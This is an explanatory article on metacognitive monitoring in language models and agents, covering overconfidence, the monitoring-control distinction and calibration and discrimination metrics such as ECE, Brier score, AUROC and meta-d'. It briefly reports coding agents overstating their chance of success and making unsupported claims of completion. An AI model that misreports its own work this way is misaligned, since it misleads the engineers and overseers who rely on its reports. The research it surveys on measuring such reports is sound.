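# Metacognitive monitoring in AI: how systems judge their own learning and performance

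## What metacognitive monitoring is

Metacognitive monitoring is the ability to judge one's own learning and performance, including whether an answer is right, whether a task is going well, and whether new material has been learned. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1960s, mainly through experiments on memory. Since about 2023, a growing number of researchers have asked whether language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, can do the same.

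*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) begins with an example from software engineering. An engineer is considering giving an error in a login service to a coding agent, which is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. Before any code is written, an agent inspects the problem and estimates a 72% chance of success. Partway through the work, an agent following the progress estimates 78%. Another agent reviews the finished patch and estimates 92%, but the patch fails. All these agents run on the same model, so the 92% is the model's estimate for work done by the same model, even though a different agent wrote the code.

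A single failure is little evidence against a 92% estimate, since eight in every hundred such patches should fail. Overconfidence becomes visible over many tasks. One model in the study predicted success 73% of the time on average but succeeded 35% of the time. The problem has persisted. When Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build other agents in *AgentSWE*, the recurring failures included unsupported claims of completion.

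In the engineer's case, writing the patch was the task, and estimating 92% was monitoring. Acting on that estimate, such as by submitting the patch or asking a person to look first, is metacognitive control. If the system had given the bad patch an estimate of 10%, it would have done the engineer very little harm.

### Monitoring and control

The terms for these distinctions come from psychology. In the title of a 1979 article, the developmental psychologist John Flavell called metacognition and cognitive monitoring a new area of inquiry. Later authors trace to that article the idea of metacognitive knowledge, which is what people know in general about their own abilities and habits. Someone who knows they are bad with names has metacognitive knowledge, and they are monitoring when they notice that they have just forgotten the name of the person in front of them.

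Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, provided the framework that most later work uses. They divided cognition into an object level, which carries out the task, and a meta level, which contains a model of the object level. In monitoring, information flows up from the object level and updates that model. In control, information flows down from the meta level and starts, continues or stops an action. They compared monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Control alone gives the meta level no information about the object level. For example, a coding agent with a fixed rule to attempt every task three times exercises a kind of control, but the rule provides no information about whether the first attempt worked.

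Nelson and Narens also proposed treating people's reports about their own minds as data to explain, much as a student of optics examines a telescope to find out what it shows correctly and where it distorts, instead of trusting the view as an early astronomer did. This approach carries over well to machines. A researcher can compare a model's output of "92%" with what happens, without first deciding whether it faithfully reports anything inside the model.

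Errors at the two levels are easy to confuse. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, students could study each item for as long as they liked and were told to continue until they were sure they would recall it. They later recalled 49%. That figure alone is consistent with two explanations. The students may have been sure but wrong, which would be a failure of monitoring; Nelson and Narens point out that people may judge an item by what is still in short-term memory, which doesn't predict later recall well. Or they may have stopped before they were sure, which would be a failure of control.

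The same ambiguity appears in work on language models. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) let models decide whether to take on tasks when failure was costly. The models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates of success, but turned out badly because those estimates were too high, which is a failure of monitoring.

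In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) gave 16 models tasks with parts drawn from each model's weaker subjects, and counted how often a model attempted such a part alone and got it wrong. Showing the models their own past scores made no significant difference. An outside program that used those scores to restrict what the models attempted cut the rate from 0.600 to 0.143. Wang takes this as evidence of a gap between knowing and doing. However, some of the drop is built into the measure. Abstaining or delegating never counts as a failure, so a program that blocks attempts will lower the rate however well the model judges itself. The lack of a significant change when models saw their own scores is more informative.

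Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, looked for the link between the two levels in a simple choice. After each answer, a model had to keep it or withdraw it, and the score was

$$\Delta = P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{wrong}) - P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{right}).$$

A score near zero means that the model withdraws right and wrong answers at about the same rate. Of 20 models, eight averaged at least 15 percentage points, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 highest at 39. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although nearly all of them were right on most of the tasks. Five models kept nearly every answer, which Cacioli describes as consistent with monitoring without control. It is equally consistent with no monitoring, since a system with no signal of its own errors could also keep every answer. Withdrawing mostly wrong answers shows that monitoring and control are working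 together, but when a model keeps or withdraws nearly everything, another measurement is needed to find out which is missing.

### A definition by what a system can do

Language model researchers use the word "metacognition" loosely. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no agreed definition. Many papers apply the term to any procedure in which a model reflects on a draft and revises it. This usage doesn't separate monitoring from control, and the procedure may involve little of either.

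Google DeepMind published a more exact definition in March 2026. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) set out ten cognitive faculties that they expect a generally intelligent system to need. One is metacognition, which they divide into knowledge, monitoring and control. They define metacognitive monitoring as "the ability to monitor the state of cognitive processes", with the state of learning and current performance as examples, and list four abilities under it.

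Confidence calibration is the ability to estimate accurately how likely an action is to succeed or a response to be correct; the 92% was an attempt at such an estimate. Most of the literature uses "calibration" more narrowly, to mean agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of success, and distinguishes it from discrimination, the tendency of confidence to be higher for successes than for failures. Judgments of learning track progress while a system takes in new information. For example, an agent that has just read the manual for an unfamiliar programming library may predict how well it can now use the library. Error monitoring means noticing a mistake, such as having made the last edit in the wrong file. Source judgments are about where a piece of information came from, such as whether the agent read a function's name in the engineer's code or generated a plausible name itself.

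Burnell and colleagues define all their faculties by what a system accomplishes, not how, so whether a system meets the definition depends on its performance and not on whether it is conscious. The mechanism may still affect how well a good test result generalizes. Steyvers and Peters (2025) explain in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* that people's confidence is thought to rest on a separate evaluation of the processes that led to a decision, and that language models may not form such an evaluation unless prompted to. For example, a model that simply gives lower confidence on longer questions will look like a good monitor only on tests where the longer questions are harder.

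Metacognition is also one of the areas where Burnell and colleagues saw large gaps in existing benchmarks. Their proposed remedy includes comparing AI systems with people. A demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks as the AI systems, with the same instructions, response format and tools, and each system's score would be its place in the distribution of human scores. This comparison matters for metacognition because people also monitor themselves poorly. Steyvers and Peters cite work in which humans and language models on the same task both tended to be overconfident and were about equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

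DeepMind opened a public competition with $200,000 in prizes to get the missing tests built. The day after the paper's date, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the competition in *Measuring progress toward AGI*. Cacioli developed one of the battery's six tasks for the competition. Newer tests do not all measure the same thing. The monitoring task in *AwarenessBench* (2026) checks whether a model can identify which conditions in a problem were relevant to its answer, and counts a right answer with the wrong conditions as a monitoring failure. But a model could identify the conditions by solving the problem again, with no access to how it first reached the answer.

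A test of monitoring can measure a model alone or the whole system it runs in. Burnell and colleagues prefer to evaluate the whole system, including its tools. On that view, the engineer's coding agent and its reviewer can form one system, in which case the 92% counts as self-monitoring. They acknowledge the drawback that the result then depends partly on the software around the model.

### Judgments before, during and after a task

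The estimates of 72%, 78% and 92% came at different moments and relied on different evidence. Before a task, a system has the instructions and whatever it can inspect without attempting the task, so its estimate is a forecast based on signs of difficulty. During the task, it has a partial record of its own work. Afterwards, it has the finished product, but often no independent check of whether the product is correct. A forecast can be used to decide whether to start, a mid-task judgment to stop a failing attempt before it takes more time, and a judgment afterwards to decide whether a person needs to review the result.

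Nelson and Narens distinguished several kinds of monitoring in human memory. Ease-of-learning judgments come before study and predict which items will be hard to learn. Judgments of learning come during or after study and predict later recall of items the person can recall now. Feeling-of-knowing judgments predict whether the person will later remember an item they cannot recall now. Confidence judgments, by contrast, concern an answer already given. The three kinds of prediction do not correlate highly with one another, so skill at one is weak evidence of skill at another. The lack of a high correlation led Nelson and Narens to suspect that the predictions draw on somewhat different aspects of memory.

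Cacioli found hints of a similar split in language models. In one task, models chose before answering whether to answer directly for full credit if right, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best at withdrawing wrong answers afterwards, answered directly 98.6% of the time. Across the 20 models, the correlation between the two behaviours was only 0.17, with an interval wide enough to include a fairly strong relation. The payoffs also weaken the evidence for a split, because a model that expects to be right more than half the time on every question does best by always answering directly. A high rate of direct answers may therefore reflect good judgment.

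### How language models and agents work

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability in the standard form is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The software around the model picks a token, often at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It repeats this many times to produce a long answer.

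Two different things might be called such a system's confidence. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probability that the model assigns to the token "B", or ask the model for a percentage, which it generates as text. The 92% was of the second kind. The model generated it the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in the formula makes it match the token probabilities. Those probabilities are also a limited measure of confidence, because they describe only which token comes next. If the model could word a correct answer in five ways, the answer's probability may be spread over all five.

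An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model generates an action, such as a command to run the tests, and a surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model reads this result as its next observation and generates another action. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or reaches a step limit. The full sequence of observations, reasoning and actions is the trajectory, and confidence in an agent's success has to cover all of it. If a task takes 20 steps, each step independently succeeds 98% of the time, and no mistake can be repaired, the agent completes the task only about 67% of the time. Real agents repair some mistakes, so the true figure could be higher, but a model that is rightly confident in each step can still greatly overestimate its chance of completing the task.

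### What "learning" means for such a system

In judgments of learning, "learning" can mean at least three things for a language model. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The model gets most of its general knowledge this way. In fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the weights again for a narrower purpose, using example answers, human ratings or rewards for completing tasks. In-context learning doesn't change the weights. Instead, examples, instructions or feedback in the text the model is currently processing (its context) change its later outputs.

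A deployed model with fixed weights can learn only in context. It can still use what it learned in pretraining and fine-tuning, but it cannot store anything new in its weights. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only in training or in context, and argue that to behave robustly, they would need to keep acquiring and retaining knowledge over time.

In-context learning can improve monitoring itself. When Barkan and colleagues put experiences of failure into the context, some models became less overconfident and made significantly better decisions, while others did not improve. Any such gain lasts only as long as the record of failure stays in the context. Developers can extend the gain by having an agent save notes to a file that a later run reads, but the weights still do not change, and the later run has only what the notes contain. So when a chatbot without such a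 memory accepts a correction and says it will get this right next time, it may well be correct about the rest of the conversation, but it has no basis for saying so about a new one.

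## How a confidence report is scored

Scoring confidence requires many tasks. Each task $i$ provides two numbers: the reported confidence $p_i$, between 0 and 1, and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Two imaginary systems attempt the same ten tasks, and each succeeds on five. System A reports 50% confidence every time. System B reports 90% on each success and 80% on each failure. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) uses the same pattern for a person answering general knowledge questions. B's reports are far too high, but anyone who knew the pattern could use them to identify every failure. A's reports match its success rate but don't show which tasks failed. The common scores rank these two systems differently because some measure calibration, some measure discrimination, and one mixes them.

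### Overconfidence and calibration error

Overconfidence is the mean report minus the success rate, when that difference is positive:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i.$$

Mean confidence minus accuracy is 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 for A and 0.85 − 0.50 = 0.35 for B. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a system that reported 0% confidence on its five successes and 100% on its five failures would also score 0.

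Expected calibration error (ECE) removes much of this cancelling. The evaluator sorts the reports into bins, usually of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the success rate there:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of reports in bin $b$. All of A's reports fall in one bin, with confidence 0.5 and accuracy 0.5, so its ECE is 0. With ten bins, B's reports fall into two. The 90% bin has accuracy 1, a gap of 0.1, and the 80% bin has accuracy 0, a gap of 0.8. Each holds half the tasks, which gives an ECE of 0.45. It exceeds B's overconfidence of 0.35 because B's slight underconfidence on successes now adds to the total.

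A's perfect score shows the main weakness of ECE. Any system can bring its ECE close to zero by always reporting its overall success rate, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out. The problem is easy to miss when accuracy is high. A model that is right 93% of the time and always reports 95% has an ECE of only 0.02, but its confidence is useless for finding the 7% of answers it gets wrong.

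The result also depends on the choice of bins. With four equal-width bins instead of ten, 80% and 90% both fall in the top one, where the average confidence is 0.85 and the accuracy is 0.5. B's ECE drops from 0.45 to 0.35 although none of its reports have changed. Narrow bins can instead inflate ECE, because each may hold only a few tasks, and chance gaps between confidence and accuracy do not cancel once the formula has taken their absolute values. Suppose a system reports 50% on tasks that it has a 50% chance of completing. Its ECE will average about 0.12 over ten tasks and about 0.013 over a thousand, purely by chance. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), a study of reasoning models, therefore adds a version with an equal number of reports in every bin. This avoids nearly empty bins, but someone still has to choose the number of bins.

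### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between report and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

The score here is the mean squared error, so lower is better. System A is off by 0.5 on every task and scores 0.25. System B is off by 0.1 on five tasks and by 0.8 on the other five, so it scores (0.01 + 0.64)/2 = 0.325, which is worse than A.

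The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a system gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. To see why, suppose that a task will succeed with probability $q$, given everything the system has to go on, and that the system reports $p$. The squared error is $(1-p)^2$ with probability $q$ and $p^2$ with probability $1-q$, so its expected value is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = p^2 - 2pq + q = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

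The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when $p = q$. If $q$ is 0.7, an honest report of 70% has an expected score of 0.21. Reporting 90% raises it to 0.25, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.30.

Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the true chance of success is 70%, then under the absolute error $|p - y|$ a report of 70% has an expected error of 0.42, while a report of 100% has an expected error of only 0.30, so exaggerating improves the expected score. This matters a good deal when developers use a score as a training reward. The logarithmic score, $-\ln p$ after a success and $-\ln(1-p)$ after a failure, is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A report of 99.9% on a failed task receives a penalty of 6.9, while the Brier penalty cannot exceed 1.

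ECE is not proper in this sense. Suppose a system can tell which half of its tasks have a 90% chance of success and which half have a 10% chance. Reporting those figures gives it an expected Brier score of 0.09, while reporting 50% for every task gives it a worse score of 0.25. Over enough tasks, its ECE is close to zero either way, so ECE doesn't penalize the system for withholding what it can tell about each task.

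The Brier score can be split into three parts, which explains why B does worse than A. Group the tasks by the confidence reported. If group $k$ has $n_k$ tasks, report $p_k$ and success rate $\bar y_k$, and the overall success rate is $\bar y$, then

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}.$$

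Uncertainty depends only on how often the system succeeds. The calibration term is like ECE but averages the squared gaps between confidence and success rate, and resolution measures how far the success rates at different confidence levels lie from the overall rate. A's score is 0.25 + 0 − 0 = 0.25, and B's is 0.25 + 0.325 − 0.25 = 0.325. B has the highest resolution possible on these tasks, but its calibration penalty is larger than its resolution. The Brier score combines these terms into one number, so two systems with the same score may have quite different faults.

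### AUROC

AUROC measures discrimination alone. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as a bet: draw one success and one failure at random, and bet that the success received the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting as half. If $P$ is the set of reports on successes and $Q$ the set of reports on failures,

$$\text{AUROC}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{|P|\,|Q|}\sum_{a\in P}\sum_{b\in Q} h(a,b),$$

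where $h(a,b)$ is 1 if $a > b$, 0.5 if they are equal, and 0 otherwise. The ten tasks give 25 such pairs. For A every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, the level of chance. For B the success has the higher report in all 25, so its AUROC is 1.

The name, area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, comes from an equivalent calculation. For every possible confidence threshold, the curve plots the share of successes above the threshold against the share of failures above it. The area under the curve equals the chance of winning the bet.

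AUROC depends only on the order of the reports, so B would still score 1 if it reported 2% on successes and 1% on failures. A good AUROC is therefore no evidence that the percentages match the actual success rates. On one set of multiple-choice questions that Steyvers and Peters describe, GPT-3.5 had an AUROC of 0.778 but was still overconfident.

### Why B can be repaired and A cannot

B's fault is in how it labels its confidence levels, and a fixed formula can relabel them. Platt scaling, a standard method, passes each report through an S-shaped curve:

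$$p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(ap+b)}}.$$

The evaluator fits $a$ and $b$ using tasks with known outcomes. When $a$ is positive, the curve always rises, so it keeps the reports in the same order.

B's reports separate its successes from its failures perfectly, so a perfect fit would need an infinitely steep curve. Platt's original method avoids this by replacing the targets of 1 and 0 with $(n_1+1)/(n_1+2)$ for successes and $1/(n_0+2)$ for failures, where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of successes and failures. With five of each, the targets are 6/7 and 1/7. The curve with $a \approx 35.84$ and $b \approx -30.46$ meets both targets, changing a report of 90% to about 86% and a report of 80% to about 14%. With more tasks, the new reports would be closer to 100% and 0%.

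| | System A | System B | B after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.02 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A always reports 50%, so any formula applied to its reports gives the same number for its successes and its failures, whatever $a$ and $b$ are. The best such number is the 50% it already reports.

This makes discrimination the harder property to add from outside, though correcting B's reports has limits too. The scores in the last column are too favorable because they test the curve on the same ten tasks used to fit it, and a fair test would use new ones. If the new tasks are harder, B may succeed at a different rate when it reports 80%, which would make the old curve wrong. Until someone has collected outcomes and fitted a curve, a user sees only B's raw report of 80% on a task that B will fail.

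### Correcting for skill at the task

Task difficulty also complicates comparing the AUROC of two systems, or of one system on two tasks, because confidence is easier to get right on easy tasks. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of someone who guesses at random between two options. About half the answers are right by luck, and the guesser cannot tell them from the wrong ones. The guesser's AUROC on this task will therefore be about 0.5, however good their self-monitoring is in general.

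Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, can correct for this. It starts with a task that has two possible answers. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes one such task, in which language models had to decide whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. Suppose a model sees 500 altered sentences and 500 intact ones, and answers "altered" for 420 of the altered sentences and 80 of the intact ones. Its hit rate is 0.84 and its false-alarm rate is 0.16.

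The theory treats each sentence as producing some amount of internal evidence that it was altered. Across sentences the evidence follows a bell curve, one for altered sentences and one for intact ones, and the model answers "altered" when the evidence exceeds a cut-off. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is the model's sensitivity:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

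where $z$ converts a proportion into the matching position on a standard bell curve. Here $z(0.84) \approx 0.99$ and $z(0.16) \approx -0.99$, so $d'$ is about 2. A guesser has a $d'$ of 0.

An ideal observer would base its confidence on the same evidence as its answer and report high confidence when that evidence lies far from the cut-off. Its AUROC follows from $d'$. If the observer has no preference for either answer, a $d'$ of 1 gives 69% accuracy and an AUROC of about 0.66, and a $d'$ of 2 gives 84% accuracy and an AUROC of about 0.80. The difference in AUROC comes entirely from skill at the task, since an ideal observer makes the best possible use of its evidence at either $d'$.

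Meta-$d'$ runs this calculation backwards. It is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings actually observed. Say the model in the example labels each answer "high" or "low" confidence, in the same proportions for "altered" and "intact" answers. It gives high confidence to 375 of its 840 right answers (45%) and 35 of its 160 wrong ones (22%). An ideal observer with a $d'$ of 2 that gave high confidence to the same share of its wrong answers would give it to about 68% of its right ones, so the model falls well short. The figures of 45% and 22% are about what an ideal observer with a $d'$ of 1 would produce. Meta-$d'$ is therefore about 1, and

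$$\text{M-ratio} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'} \approx \frac{1}{2} = 0.5.$$

In Fleming and Lau's terms, the model lost about half the evidence available for the decision when it rated its confidence. With more than two confidence levels, researchers fit meta-$d'$ to all the ratings at once. An M-ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflected all the evidence behind the answers. The ratio can exceed 1 if the system gains information after answering, for instance by checking its work before giving a rating.

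Servajean and Servajean applied this to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508, all released in 2025. The models judged whether sentences had missing words, whether they were positive or negative, and whether they came from speech or writing. Each task had 10,000 or 20,000 trials, with confidence rated on a five-point scale. The M-ratios ran from about 0.65 to 0.90, all below the ideal. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the M-ratio did not differ significantly between tasks, but AUROC did, rising and falling with $d'$. The two measures sometimes ranked confidence reports differently. For example, Mistral had a higher M-ratio on speech and writing than DeepSeek had on positive and negative sentences, but a lower AUROC.

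The M-ratio slightly overcorrects for task difficulty. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on human data and found that AUROC and meta-$d'$ rose strongly as tasks got easier, while the M-ratio fell slightly. The M-ratio was also an unstable measure of individuals, with a day-to-day reliability of only 0.42 (1 is perfect) even with 400 trials a day.

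### What the M-ratio assumes about a language model

These formulas rely on roughly constant difficulty and bell curves of equal width, assumptions that language model tests often break. Fleming and Lau assume that difficulty stays about the same so that changes in accuracy come from noise inside the observer. Most question sets for language models mix easy and hard items, and Rahnev notes that mixing conditions can strongly affect the scores.

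The need for a choice between two answers is a bigger obstacle, because chatbots mostly answer open questions. Labelling each open answer right or wrong does not solve this, as Cacioli (2026) explains in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*. Both $d'$ and meta-$d'$ then come from the same table of correctness against confidence, which keeps the M-ratio near 1 however the model behaves. An earlier version of that paper had used the ratio this way. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*, instead give models binary-choice problems and compute a ratio much like the M-ratio. This fits the theory better, but results from choosing between two options may not carry over to writing an answer from scratch.

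For open questions Cacioli uses a measure from information theory:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}.$$

The measure divides the uncertainty that the confidence removes by the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before anyone sees the confidence. System A scores 0 and System B scores 1. In tests of four small open models on trivia questions, the scores ran from 0.151 to 0.300 and ranked the models in the same order as AUROC did. The measure adjusts for how often a model is right, but it has no equivalent of the ideal observer, so it cannot separate good monitoring from an easy task, which the M-ratio aims to do.

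### Scoring an agent at every step

Reporting confidence at each step of a long task gives an agent new ways to score well for the wrong reasons. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) uses four versions of AUROC to tell these apart. The agent attempts each task several times and reports its confidence at every step. Each step takes the outcome of the whole attempt, so every step of a failed attempt counts as a failure.

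Pooled AUROC compares every step from a successful attempt with every step from a failed one, across all tasks. It can be high just because some tasks are easier than others. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at an easy task and succeeds nine times, then makes ten at a hard task and succeeds once. It reports 90% confidence on every attempt at the easy task and 10% on every attempt at the hard one. Of the 100 pairs of a success and a failure, 81 are in the right order, 18 are ties and one is in the wrong order, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90. The ECE is zero and the Brier score is low, at 0.09. But within either task the agent gives every attempt the same confidence, so its reports don't help identify which attempts failed.

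Between-task AUROC isolates this knowledge of difficulty. It replaces each report with the average confidence for its task, so that all comparisons within a task become ties. Within-task AUROC does the reverse. It calculates a separate AUROC for each task that has both successful and failed attempts, and averages them:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{s\in M}\text{AUROC}(P_s, Q_s),$$

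where $M$ is the set of tasks with mixed outcomes, and $P_s$ and $Q_s$ are the reports from successful and failed attempts at task $s$. In the example above it is 0.5.

Within-task AUROC can still be high because of where a step falls in the attempt. Failed attempts often run longer, since the agent keeps trying until it reaches its step limit. Imagine a task with one successful attempt of 10 steps and one failed attempt of 30. If confidence simply falls by the same amount at every step, whatever is happening, the AUROC is 0.83. The late steps have low confidence and all belong to the failure, so the agent appears to foresee failure when its confidence only tracks how near the attempt is to the step limit. Depth-matched within-task AUROC removes this effect by comparing only steps with the same number in attempts at the same task:

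$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{matched}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(s,t)\in C}\text{AUROC}(P_{s,t}, Q_{s,t}),$$

where $C$ is the set of task and step combinations that both a successful and a failed attempt reached. In the 10-step and 30-step example it is 0.5.

Hathidara measured all four for an agent that ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The last column shows the scores for a rule that ignores the agent and just ranks earlier steps above later ones.

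| Version of AUROC, over all steps | Pairs of steps compared | Agent's confidence | Step number alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any success with any failure | 0.740 | 0.817 |
| Between-task | The same, using task averages | 0.884 | not given |
| Within-task | Same task | 0.651 | 0.750 |
| Depth-matched within-task | Same task and same step number | 0.633 | 0.5 |

Counting steps scores higher than the agent's pooled 0.740. Most of the agent's discrimination comes from telling easy tasks from hard ones. After matching, the agent retains only a modest ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one.

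Between-task discrimination can help someone choose which tasks to give the agent, where knowledge of difficulty is valuable. Deciding whether to stop an attempt already under way requires within-task discrimination, preferably matched by depth.

### Rare outcomes, small samples and wrong labels

When successes or failures are rare, a constant report gets a good Brier score as well as a good ECE. In Hathidara's ALFWorld test about 20% of attempts succeeded, but only 5.7% of steps came from successful attempts. A constant report of 5.7% at every step would score 0.057 × 0.943 ≈ 0.054, far better than the agent's actual 0.250. A simple remedy is to compare each Brier score with the best constant report on the same data:

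$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{BS}}{\bar y(1-\bar y)}.$$

A perfect forecaster scores 1 and the constant report scores 0. System A scores 0. System B scores −0.3, which rises to 0.92 after Platt scaling. The ALFWorld agent scores about −3.65.

AUROC does not change with the success rate, so a high value can mislead when failures are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patches are faulty, and that a confidence threshold flags nine of them along with 10% of the sound patches. That is consistent with an AUROC of about 0.9, but only nine of the 108 flagged patches, or 8%, are faulty.

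Small samples affect AUROC as much as ECE. If a system assigned ten different confidence levels at random to five successes and five failures, it would reach an AUROC of 0.8 or more about one time in 13. Agent tests can look much larger than they are, because hundreds of steps may share a handful of outcomes. Hathidara therefore estimates uncertainty in his live tests by resampling whole tasks instead of single steps. Within-task measures have the least data, because tasks with only successes or only failures drop out. Only 20 of the 128 ALFWorld tasks had mixed outcomes. In a shopping simulation where the agent succeeded less than 1% of the time, only two or three tasks had mixed outcomes, too few for a useful estimate.

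Every formula here also assumes that the outcomes $y_i$ were marked correctly. Earlier versions of Cacioli's paper reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence, across all four models. But the program marking the answers had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mostly because it didn't recognise a right answer inside a longer sentence. With a better marking program, the model whose confidence had been most informative fell to third. The correlation between accuracy and informativeness weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on one set of questions and disappeared on the other.

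## How confidence is obtained from a system

Researchers have five common ways to get a confidence estimate from a language model. They can ask for a number, read the model's token probabilities, repeat a question and count matching answers, train a classifier on the model's internal activity, or offer a choice whose best option depends on how likely the model is to be right. These methods often give different figures for the same answer.

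In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tested several ways to obtain confidence from a language model. Their larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in the right format. Open questions have no answer letters whose probabilities researchers can read, so the team had the model propose an answer and then judge whether it was true. They used the probability it gave to "True", called P(True), as its confidence. P(True) worked better when the model saw many of its own sampled answers before judging one. The team also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, without reference to any proposed answer. P(IK) rose, as it should, when the context held a relevant source or a hint, but it was less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

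Many companies now offer models through interfaces that hide token probabilities, so researchers more often ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Later comparisons of the methods conflict. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) recounts that Tian and colleagues found stated scores better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, Ni and colleagues found token probabilities better on less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues found agreement among samples better than stated scores. The paper itself finds that the best-performing method can change with the way of measuring, even when the answers are the same.

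### A question about sawmills

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) asked xAI's Grok 3 for the date of the patch that added sawmills to the video game Terraria. The question comes from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Grok 3 answered May 16, 2011, and the tokens of that answer had an average probability of 0.74.

In a later game, Grok 3 could answer the same question or pass it to a teammate who had answered 5 of 50 earlier questions correctly. It passed, adding that it would have answered May 16, 2011. A player trying to win should pass only if it thinks its own chance of being right is below about 10%. Taken literally, Grok 3's choice therefore implies less than 10% confidence in that date, while its token probabilities imply 74%.

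### A stated number

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is, as a number. The model generates text such as "95", which a program converts to 0.95. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) requests the answer and the number together, while *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model its finished response and then requests the number. This method works with any chatbot. But if Grok 3 had replied "95" to the sawmill question, it would be hard to know how much that figure depended on the question.

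Models reuse a few numbers when they report confidence. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models how confident they were in their answers to questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. On the usual scale of 0 to 100, each model's three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 on 68% of questions, and was right on 79% of those.

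Dai and Wang then changed the confidence scale. Averaged over seven models, their version of the M-ratio was 0.76 on a scale of 0–100, 0.82 on 0–20 and 0.70 on 0–5. All seven models did better on 0–20 than on 0–100, although GPT-5.2 gained only 0.03. The models did much worse on a scale of 60–100, because they kept reporting numbers near the top.

In calculating these ratios, Dai and Wang counted a report as "high confidence" if it was above 0.9 or 0.95 of the way up the scale. On scales of 0–5 and 0–10, only the top value passes either cut-off, so coarse scales may have done poorly partly because of the cut-offs. They also computed $d'$ from confidence on right and wrong answers, not from a choice between two options, so their ratio differs from the one Fleming and Lau describe. The advantage of the 0–20 scale has some separate support, because expected calibration error fell by 0.02 to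 0.04 for each of the six main models.

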